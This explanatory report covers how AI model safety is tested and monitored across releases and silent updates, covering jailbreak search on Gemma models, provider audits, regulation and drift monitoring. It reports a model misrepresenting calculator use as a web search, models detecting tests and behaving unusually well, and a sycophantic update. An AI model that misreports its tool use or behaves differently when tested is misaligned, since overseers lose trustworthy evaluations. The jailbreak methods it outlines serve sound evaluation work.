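A tester can search for new attacks on each release instead of reusing a fixed set of prompts. Mitra did this with four generations of Google's open Gemma models in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (June 2026, revised November 2026). The search program kept a grid of attacks, with one cell for each combination of strategy (such as role play), encoding (such as Base64) and area of harm. It repeatedly altered and combined the attacks, replacing the attack in a cell whenever a variant for that cell scored higher.

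Mitra ran the search three times for each model. The success rate is the share of attacks in the final grid that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a language model with 8 billion parameters. The table also gives the results for 400 unmodified prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

| Model | New attacks (mean ± standard deviation) | Unchanged HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
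| Gemma 1, 7B | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 4.6% |

Every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few to reach conventional statistical significance. When two models are compared, their six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of those divisions are as extreme as the one observed, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. A fourth run per model would have allowed a p-value as low as 2/70, or about 0.03.

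The judge is another source of uncertainty. A larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 answers that the first judge had labelled harmful. The first version of the study counted every non-refusal as a success, which gave success rates of 34% to 69%. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least under both definitions of success.

Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training but does not test this. Gemma 4 also accepts images, the models differ in size, and all the attacks used text.

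Comparing only Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 would have missed the rise in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the security of AI-written code. In three model families, the gap between working code and secure code widened in the middle generation, then narrowed in the newest to less than it had been in the first.

### Fixed and renewed tests

Mitra also replayed each model's attacks on the other generations, where only 1.4% to 7.9% of them drew harmful answers. For attacks replayed on Gemma 3, the rate was 4.5% to 6.7%. A tester who reused the attacks developed against Gemma 2 would have seen their success rate fall from 19% to less than 7% on Gemma 3, and might have concluded that the new model was much safer, even though new attacks on it succeeded 34% of the time.

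The HarmBench results contradict Mitra's conclusion that static benchmarks would miss the pattern entirely. Gemma 3 was also the most vulnerable generation on HarmBench's 400 fixed prompts. An important difference is that nobody had optimised these prompts against Gemma 2. A fixed test can compare releases fairly if its prompts were not chosen for their success against one of them.

Fixed tests also become less informative as developers learn to block familiar attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried old techniques, such as ciphers and standard role-play templates, about 47,000 times on each of two Anthropic models. These techniques succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Attacks in which another language model rewrote the request after each refusal succeeded 8.5% and 5.0% of the time,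 respectively.

Changing the attacks between tests makes it harder to tell why a result has changed. Franco later tested Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests and the same five judges, but with a newer attacking model. Across two kinds of attack, the success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. The increase could reflect a weaker release, a stronger attacker, or both. Franco notes that running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but did not run that test.

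The same prompts can give different results if the settings change. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. Its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice when step-by-step reasoning was off, but only 1 point lower when reasoning was on. A comparison of releases should therefore test both under the same settings, including every setting users can choose.

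### Linking old and new tests

A tester can keep a core of unchanged prompts and add new ones for each release. Suppose attacks using the core prompts succeed 20% of the time on the old release and 15% on the new one, while attacks using newly written prompts succeed 30% of the time on the new release. The drop from 20% to 15% indicates that the new release resists familiar attacks better. The tester cannot interpret the 30% alone, because the new prompts may simply be harder to resist.

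The tester should therefore also run the new prompts on the old release. If they succeed 40% of the time, the new release is better against both familiar and current attacks. If they succeed only 22% of the time, the new release is better against familiar attacks but worse against current ones, perhaps because its developer trained it on prompts like those in the core.

If the old release is no longer available, testers can use the core prompts to roughly estimate how often the new prompts would have succeeded on it. The odds of success on the core prompts were 0.25 (20/80) for the old release and 0.176 (15/85) for the new one, a ratio of 1.42. If the same ratio applied to the new prompts, their odds of 0.43 on the new release would correspond to odds of 0.61 on the old one, a success rate of about 38%.

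This estimate assumes that the releases differ by the same ratio on every kind of attack, which is often untrue. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the attack success rate fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime, but only from 80% to 53% for misinformation. The core should therefore cover the same areas of harm and input types as the new prompts, and the tester should compare each area separately. Storing the old release's answers is useful for checking the judges, but the tester still needs access to the old model to get its answers to the new prompts.

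The core prompts also have to stay out of training data. A tester could publish half of them and keep the rest private. If a new release improved much more on the public half, its developer had probably trained on those prompts, and the private half would give the better estimate of the change.

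## Audits of published documents and legal duties to keep monitoring

A comparison of releases helps only people who know which release they are using. The same applies to any published safety evaluation. Its results describe a live service only if three conditions hold:

1. The evaluation names one fixed snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", rather than a product such as "GPT-5".
2. Outsiders can confirm that the service runs that snapshot, with the system prompt and filters that the provider tested.
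3. The provider tests again after any change that could affect the results.

Abraham and Bucknall call such a connection a chain of custody, the courts' term for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives some theoretical support for the need for new tests. It proves that tests of a model's answers cannot reliably determine whether the model will stay safe and honest after an update. Two models can give the same answers in every test and still react differently to the same further training.

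Makers of ordinary software solved the identification problem long ago. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) explain in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a security report for such software names the exact version it covers. Anyone can then check that they have the same version by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Users of a hosted model, however, see only the name the provider gives it.

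OpenAI has offered a more detailed identifier, a "system fingerprint" that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each response. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The most stable, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one accompanied only 18.8% of its responses. "gpt-4.1" returned 223. Fingerprints therefore cannot confirm that a service is unchanged, and a new one doesn't prove that the service's behaviour changed, because it may only reflect different hardware and OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers. OpenAI now lists the feature as deprecated.

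### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much of this chain outsiders can check. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that serve other companies' models. The 29 main questions cover topics such as version names, change logs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations, and four more questions apply only to hosts. The answers had to come from public documents, terms of service or ordinary use of the endpoint.

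The nine providers averaged 16.4 of 37 possible points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The scores on individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What outsiders can find | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
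| Terms of service that permit independent benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the snapshots that general names point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1 |
| A way to verify that the service runs the evaluated snapshot | 0 |

Most providers publish substantial safety results but do not link them to the specific model versions they serve. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers who use the endpoint choose among dated snapshots, and the report does not identify which snapshots the scores apply to.

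Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the deployed model. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not all of them describe the released model. Outsiders also cannot verify that the endpoint runs the snapshot Anthropic names.

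Chatbot apps are even harder to trace. Seven of the nine providers run one, and none discloses which dated snapshot the app uses. Safety test results from the endpoint may therefore not apply to the app, as Grok 4's different scores on its website and endpoint suggest.

Six of the seven hosts met three of the four host criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate labels each version with a hash and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall consider the strongest identification in their sample. Customers must still trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, but the practice shows that a commercial host can offer permanent version labels.

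One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently, so the study has no measure of agreement between raters. The paper also contains at least one inconsistency, giving the number of providers that document changes in a model's behaviour as both three and four. A one-point difference would hardly affect the average. The zero in the last row of the table is more reliable than the totals because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

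### The ICML audit and its four probes

Another ICML paper from 2026, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached a similar conclusion about seven model developers and six hosts. A company passed only if its public documents identified the evaluated version, showed users which version was answering them, and explained when a change in behaviour would lead to new tests or limit earlier safety claims. None of the 13 passed. The two audits agree partly because they examined the same kind of public document, so they are not fully independent evidence.

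The ICML audit also included four small experiments on live services:

- **Response type.** The first probe looked at answers that steer a user away from a risky request without refusing it.
- **Endpoint.** The second compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, an open model, and found that behaviour varied between them.
- **Language.** The third found differences between languages within a single deployment.
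- **Time.** The fourth repeated its prompts over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness from the answers, and found that behaviour could still vary.

The 30-day probe is the most relevant to silent updates, but it cannot show that one occurred. The paper states that the variation cannot be attributed to a particular cause, and it presents the probes as illustrations rather than estimates of how common such changes are.

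*The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports different patterns of refusal from one model reached through two serving routes. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it. The test used only 100 cases, so it shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

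### An audit that went out of date

The missing link would matter less if services stayed the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether they do by repeating a fairness audit. Language models decided how much to invest in a start-up based on its business pitch, while the founder's name and university varied. One of the four models audited in September 2025, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later.

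In 2025, that model invested €16,950 more on average when the founder had attended an elite university. In 2026, the gap was €12,966. The overall pattern across nine comparisons of gender, origin and university had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). A third test five weeks later found almost no further change in the university gap. But Facchini repeated the audit too few times to measure the normal variation between runs, and the 2025 records do not show which model configuration was used. The direction of the bias stayed the same, so the 2025 audit was still right about whom the model favoured, but its estimate of the size of the bias no longer held.

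Facchini then read the policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral both say they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but they gave three months' notice for the two models in the study. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the redirect in its change log, but the model's responses did not mention it.

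Even a fixed snapshot does not fix everything that can affect a model's output. Anthropic promises not to change its fixed versions, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. On 1 July 2026, it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. As with the Scorecard, one person did all the coding, here with help from a language model.

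### Internal checks that documents do not show

A missing document does not prove that a provider skipped a test, since the provider may rerun its full safety tests after every change and keep the results private. Abraham and Bucknall therefore treat a low score as a lack of public evidence, not as misconduct. Conversely, a provider can publish a good policy on repeat testing and fail to follow it.

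OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users shows the limits of both kinds of inference. Outsiders learned about the company's tests and its testers' doubts only from the account OpenAI published after withdrawing the update, so a document audit a week earlier would have found neither.

Statistical monitoring from outside a company can detect that a service has changed, but not whether anyone at the company tested the change first. An auditor who wants to learn what happens inside the company needs its test records, its change log and staff who can explain them.

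### Proposed triggers for new tests

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining how large the change must be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on a benchmark, or refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, change by more than a set amount, or a new dangerous ability appears | A full new safety evaluation |
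| Behaviour | Answers to a large set of ordinary prompts drift beyond a set limit | An update to the model's documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule or tool | A disclosure within a fixed period |

The component trigger covers changes that do not alter the model's weights, which rules about models tend to miss. But by itself it leads only to disclosure. If a provider rewrites a system prompt and the model begins to answer dangerous requests, the capability trigger takes effect only if someone reruns the safety prompts. The proposal therefore works best if a short safety test also follows every component change.

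Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. Real limits would have to exceed the noise measured by a null test, and would depend on which harms people consider most serious. As with the core prompts for comparing releases, some prompts would have to stay secret so that providers could not train on them. The prompt set would also need images and sound.

### Why providers disclose little

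Providers have several reasons to be cautious about disclosure. Details of a safety filter can help attackers. In the web-page experiments described earlier, attacks were much more effective when attackers could study the defence. Outside evaluators with deep access may also see trade secrets. Industry representatives commenting on a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wrote that evaluators should work under security and confidentiality restrictions. They also objected that reports every six months would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents.

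Frequent changes add to the cost. If OpenAI had to run a full evaluation for each of the 223 fingerprints that "gpt-4.1" returned in two months, it would have to run more than three a day. Many changes are routine maintenance, and some make a model safer, so a rule that delayed them all could do harm. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed thresholds because these would raise costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make changes.

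The auditors answer that a provider can identify a version without revealing its contents. A hash does not reveal the weights, and a dated entry such as "safety filter updated" gives an attacker little help. Security is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold a filter's details than to withhold its version number.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger form of proof, in which the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the configuration. An auditor could check the signature without seeing the weights. However, the provider would have to cooperate and set up the hardware honestly, and the necessary key-management systems do not yet exist at commercial scale. The method is therefore better suited to high-stakes regulation than to everyday research.

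Six of the nine providers in the Scorecard had contract terms that forbid or may discourage independent benchmarking. Some of these terms are meant to stop competitors from copying a model, but their wording can also cover safety research. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal exemption for researchers who test services in good faith, publish their methods and notify the provider.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

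Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or for some medical devices, to monitor them after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which regulators and official assessment bodies can examine but the public generally cannot.

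In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives these dates for high-risk obligations in general. The amendment did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, lists monitoring duties for AI in regulated products as applicable from 2 August 2026. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so the duty probably has little practical effect until they apply.

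The amendment also gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template for monitoring plans. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template by February 2026.

A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change not foreseen in the original assessment that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A system already on the market when the Act's requirements begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Drift in a hospital's patient population would not change the design, so it would not bring an older private system under the Act.

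Many high-risk systems will contain another company's model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs, and the 2026 amendment added fines for failing to do so. But Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model. A company that sells a hiring tool could therefore have to monitor changes that it doesn't make and isn't told about in advance, unless its contract covers them.

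### General-purpose models under the EU code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The rules already apply to newer models. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

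The code's safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a provider must decide before release what will trigger evaluations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) then requires the provider to monitor the model after release and update its safety report if the original reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. A serious incident could invalidate those reasons, as could a material change in the model's abilities or in how people use it. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the provider must usually update the report at least every six months.

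These rules come closer to the proposed capability trigger than Article 72 does. Their main weakness for outside auditors is that the full reports go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, while the public receives at most a summary. The AI Office could therefore have evidence of retesting that neither document audit could find.

### Planned changes to medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI get approval for future changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, their risks and how the maker will test each one. After the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Congress authorised this process in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024.

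For example, the maker of an X-ray classifier could plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it reached a stated accuracy on each condition. A change outside the plan requires a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA sees the full plan, and the public sees a summary.

This system answers the objection that frequent updates make advance review impossible, at least for changes the maker can predict. However, it covers changes to the device, not changes in the patients. Makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual loss of accuracy may not produce an event that anyone recognises as a malfunction.

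### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also publish a report, including a summary of their risk assessments, when they release a new or "substantially modified" model.

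Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the law as a duty to disclose and justify any substantial modification. But each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two developers could make the same change and reach different conclusions about whether they must disclose it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors with access to internal records could check whether a developer followed its own rules for retesting, which readers of its public documents cannot do.

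### Drift and input types in the rules

Article 72 does not mention drift or require providers to monitor text, images and sound separately. However, a provider could hardly monitor performance over a system's lifetime without looking for the effects of drift. The FDA was more explicit about drift in September 2025, when it asked for public comment on how to detect declining performance in medical AI, including declines caused by changing inputs, but this request created no legal duty.

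When the rules mention types of input or output, they mostly do so to describe a system. The 2026 amendment groups conventional machine-learning systems by the data they process (structured data, sound and other signals, text, or images and video), but only to define which systems an assessment body may examine. It puts all generative AI in one category.

For general-purpose models, the EU requires developers to document the types of input and output, and the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits companies to keeping that documentation up to date. California's report must list the types of output but need not list the types of input. A developer that gave a text-only chatbot the ability to read images would have to update its EU documentation, but it would need a new California report only if it judged the modification to be substantial.

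## From an alarm to a renewed safety assessment

Laws and company policies may require a new assessment after a significant change, but an alarm does not establish that such a change has occurred. Someone has to find out what changed and whether it did harm. Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: defining normal behaviour, observing the system, detecting problems, notifying people, analysing the cause and responding. In the sources they reviewed, software did most of the detecting and notifying, while people did much of the setup and analysis.

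### What operators monitor

Operators most often monitored operational performance (such as speed, errors and cost), input drift, safety, and output drift. Only two sources described monitoring for concept drift.

Naveed and colleagues also sorted the monitored parts of a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, an agent's sequence of actions, the computing infrastructure, and the application where people use the results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. Part of this gap is unavoidable because a conventional classifier has no agent layer. But staff who monitor only the model may be unable to trace a fault that began elsewhere.

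Evidence that monitoring products work is also thin. Of 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live use. Many of the unevaluated tools were described on vendors' websites. One vendor reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but that is weak evidence of how many faults the product finds.

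The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. In the music service that Leest and colleagues studied, a real fall in listening might justify retraining the model, but if a failed database join triggered the same alarm, the join would need to be repaired. Retraining on the faulty data could teach the model that active customers are inactive.

The cause also determines how to estimate the damage. Giving more weight to similar past customers worked well when behaviour had changed but not when the join had failed. Leest and colleagues also tried a method that assumes only the recording of the data has changed. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 after the failed join but by 0.41 after a change in behaviour. When both happened at once, the two methods were off by 0.11 and 0.36, while assuming that the score had not changed was off by 0.06. Logs that show whether each join succeeded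 would help staff choose the right method.

### How many alarms are real

In the earlier example of a weekly monitor, 27% of alarms were real when 2% of weeks contained a harmful change. Over 1,000 weeks, that monitor raises 18 real alarms and 49 false ones. Running a full safety assessment after every alarm would find nothing harmful about three times out of four, but ignoring the alarms would miss 18 harmful changes. To reduce both problems, the operator could first run a smaller check, such as asking an expert to grade 100 recent answers. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones.

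| Evidence | Weeks with a harmful change | Weeks without one | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Alarm, and the check confirms it | 16.2 | 4.9 | 77% |
| Alarm, but the check does not confirm it | 1.8 | 44.1 | 4% |

Whether the operator should suspend image uploads depends on the cost of suspension and the damage it would prevent. If suspension costs €10,000 and would prevent €30,000 of damage from a harmful change, it is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds one-third. In that case, the operator should wait for the check before suspending uploads. If the damage would be €1 million, the threshold falls to 1%, and the operator should suspend uploads at the first alarm. Uploads should stay suspended even after a reassuring check, because the remaining 4% chance of harm is still above the threshold.

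*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a framework for comparing deployed language-model systems by their benefits and costs. Some harms, such as severe clinical errors, have no sensible price, so the framework excludes them from the cost calculation and sets fixed limits on their probability instead.

The second check is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor. If unusual but harmless photographs trigger both, and the check confirms 60% of the false alarms, a confirmed alarm has only a 36% chance of being real. Grading the model's answers is therefore a better check than running another test on the same inputs.

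The 2% rate of harmful weeks is also hard to estimate. For an operator who has seen one harmful week in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 10%. With the same monitor, the chance that an alarm is real could be from 1% to 67%. Recording the outcome of every investigation gradually narrows that range.

### Choosing between retraining, alerting and rolling back

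Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, turn the choice of response into explicit rules. Their framework, RAR, retrains a model only if three conditions hold:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the right answers for the new training data have arrived.
3. The model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points since before the drift.

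If the detector raises an alarm but another condition fails, RAR keeps the current model and alerts a person. It can also alert a person without a drift alarm if accuracy or data quality looks suspicious.

A retrained model must first pass a trial called a canary release. It handles 20% of requests until 300 of its answers have been checked, then all requests until another 600 have been checked. RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one is more than 3 points less accurate, does worse than always giving the most common answer, or receives corrupted inputs. If corrupted inputs caused the rollback, RAR blocks retraining until the inputs have been clean for a while or a long waiting period ends. If a poor model caused it, the wait is shorter, and a severe loss of accuracy can end it early.

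Sadeghian and colleagues compared RAR with six other policies on 13 streams of tabular data on subjects such as electricity, flights and weather. RAR did not do best overall, although they had expected it to. When retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, retraining on a schedule or after every alarm gave the best or joint-best result on every stream.

RAR did better when each retraining was counted as equal to a larger number of wrong predictions. On four streams, it beat scheduled retraining, retraining after every alarm and never retraining, but only within a certain range of that number. For the forest cover data, the range was about 146 to 1,706. In the streams with artificial changes, RAR also retrained before the change only one-eighth to one-third as often as retraining after every alarm did. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, because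 the underlying data also contained real drift.

Removing the canary release, and the rollbacks that depend on it, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining required few resources, because the canary release had rejected many models that would have been improvements. However, the researchers counted every wrong prediction equally. A chatbot's operator might be willing to reject several small improvements to avoid releasing one model that gives dangerous medical advice.

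The framework is also slow. With the default settings, going from drift to a fully tested replacement takes about 6,390 cases, or nine weeks at a hospital that does 100 X-rays a day. RAR generally did poorly on streams that changed again before it could finish.

### Simulating a release before it happens

A canary release exposes real users to the new model. Deployment simulation instead tests the model on past conversations before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

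1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grading model count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same measurements on real conversations and compare the rates.

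Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted the method using conversations with GPT-5.2. The published predictions for GPT-5.4 include a technical correction made after its release, although the researchers finalised them before looking at the real rates.

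OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares a simulated deployment with an adversarial test made of difficult prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past. Among misbehaviours whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the adversarial test 54%. The median error in the simulation's predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means predicting 15 or about 7.

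The simulation had less of an advantage over a simpler forecast, which assumed that the previous model's rate would continue. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, which a developer cannot know in advance.

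The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

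Tools are difficult to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an untested model use real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses for coding agents. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to some services.

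To test the result, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to judge which was real. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of that information, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge's instructions, so a different judge might still find flaws.

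Realistic conversations also reduce the chance that a model recognises a test and behaves unusually well. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional safety and ability tests.

The method is poorly suited to detecting rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect it to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million, so developers still need adversarial tests. Williams and colleagues also excluded conversations with file attachments, so their results do not show how well the method predicts misbehaviour involving uploaded images.

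Outside auditors can use public conversations instead of private data. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75 with recent private data.

### A month with an invented chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy's app includes a chatbot that accepts text and pictures and runs on another company's model. By 1 October 2026, staff have tested it with 300 harmful requests for each of three input types: typed text, a photograph with a typed question, and a question written inside a picture. None produced a harmful answer, so the failure rate on similar requests is probably below 1% for each type. They have also stored the chatbot's answers to 100 ordinary questions of each type.

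On 6 October, an input alarm goes off because new photographs differ from the reference data. Staff look at the most unusual ones and find many handwritten prescriptions, which customers have started to send. They also confirm that the app still resizes photographs correctly. A pharmacist grades 300 recent answers about photographs and finds six wrong (2%, 95% confidence interval 0.7% to 4.3%). The pharmacy tolerates up to 5% wrong answers, so it keeps the chatbot running and adds handwritten prescriptions to its tests.

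On 15 October, a monitor that sends fixed prompts to the endpoint detects a lasting change that the model's provider has not announced. The test results from 1 October may no longer describe the system customers are using, so the pharmacy stops accepting pictures and repeats its tests.

| Input type | Requests with a different outcome | Harmful answers to 300 harmful requests | Wrong answers to 100 ordinary questions |
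|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 12 of 400 (3%) | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Photograph with typed question | 16 of 400 (4%) | 0 → 0 | 2 → 11 |
| Question written in a picture | 60 of 400 (15%) | 0 → 24 | 3 → 3 |

The first column of results uses a measure from Abbas and colleagues, the share of requests on which two versions act differently:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, in this case an answer, a refusal or a referral to a pharmacist. Two runs of the old version differed on 3% of requests by chance, so only the 15% is clearly more than chance variation. Staff find the 24 harmful answers by following up on that 15%.

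D misses the problem with photographs because both versions answered the ordinary questions, even though the new one gave the wrong dose in nine more cases. Abbas and colleagues warn that D cannot detect a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same, and they recommend grading the answers too. D also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, because it counts replacing a refusal with a harmful answer the same as the reverse.

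An overall average could hide even the 15%. If 90% of customers' requests are typed, 9% include a photograph and 1% have the question written in a picture, the weighted average is 3.2%, about the same as the difference between two runs of the old version.

Between 16 and 22 October, the pharmacy repairs the system and tests it again. It cannot retrain the provider's model, and the old version is no longer available, so staff add software that reads text in pictures and passes it through the filter for typed questions. They also send questions about doses in photographs to a pharmacist. Because these repairs change the system, staff repeat the tests for all three input types. They write 300 new harmful requests for the pictures, since they designed the repair around the old ones. None of the requests produces a harmful answer, and refusals of ordinary questions in pictures rise only from four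 to six in 100.

**23 October: a revised safety claim.** The pharmacy accepts pictures again and replaces its old claim with this one:

> From 20 to 22 October 2026, the pharmacy tested the model then served at the endpoint, with version 8 of the system prompt and version 3 of the filter. It sent 300 harmful requests in English for each of three input types, and none produced a harmful answer, so the failure rate on similar requests is probably below 1% for each type. This claim does not cover sound, video, other languages or attackers who adapt to the chatbot's answers. Questions about doses in photographs go to a pharmacist. The claim expires on 23 January 2027, or earlier if the endpoint changes.

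### Systems that learn or remember during use

The pharmacy can test its chatbot because the model stays the same between updates, but a system that learns from each conversation has no fixed version to assess. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that updates its weights according to users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant may gradually learn to give way whenever someone objects. Its original refusal tests would then be out of date, even though nobody had attacked the assistant or released a new version.

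The post notes that, as of January 2026, leading models did not yet learn this way on a large scale. It proposes recording every update, giving safety results an expiry date, and requiring a new assessment if the system differs too much from the version evaluators tested.

The distance has to be measured from the tested version. Suppose each daily update changes the outcome for 0.1% of requests and the limit is 1%. A comparison with the previous day's version would never reach the limit, but after 100 days up to 10% of outcomes could differ from those in the original assessment.

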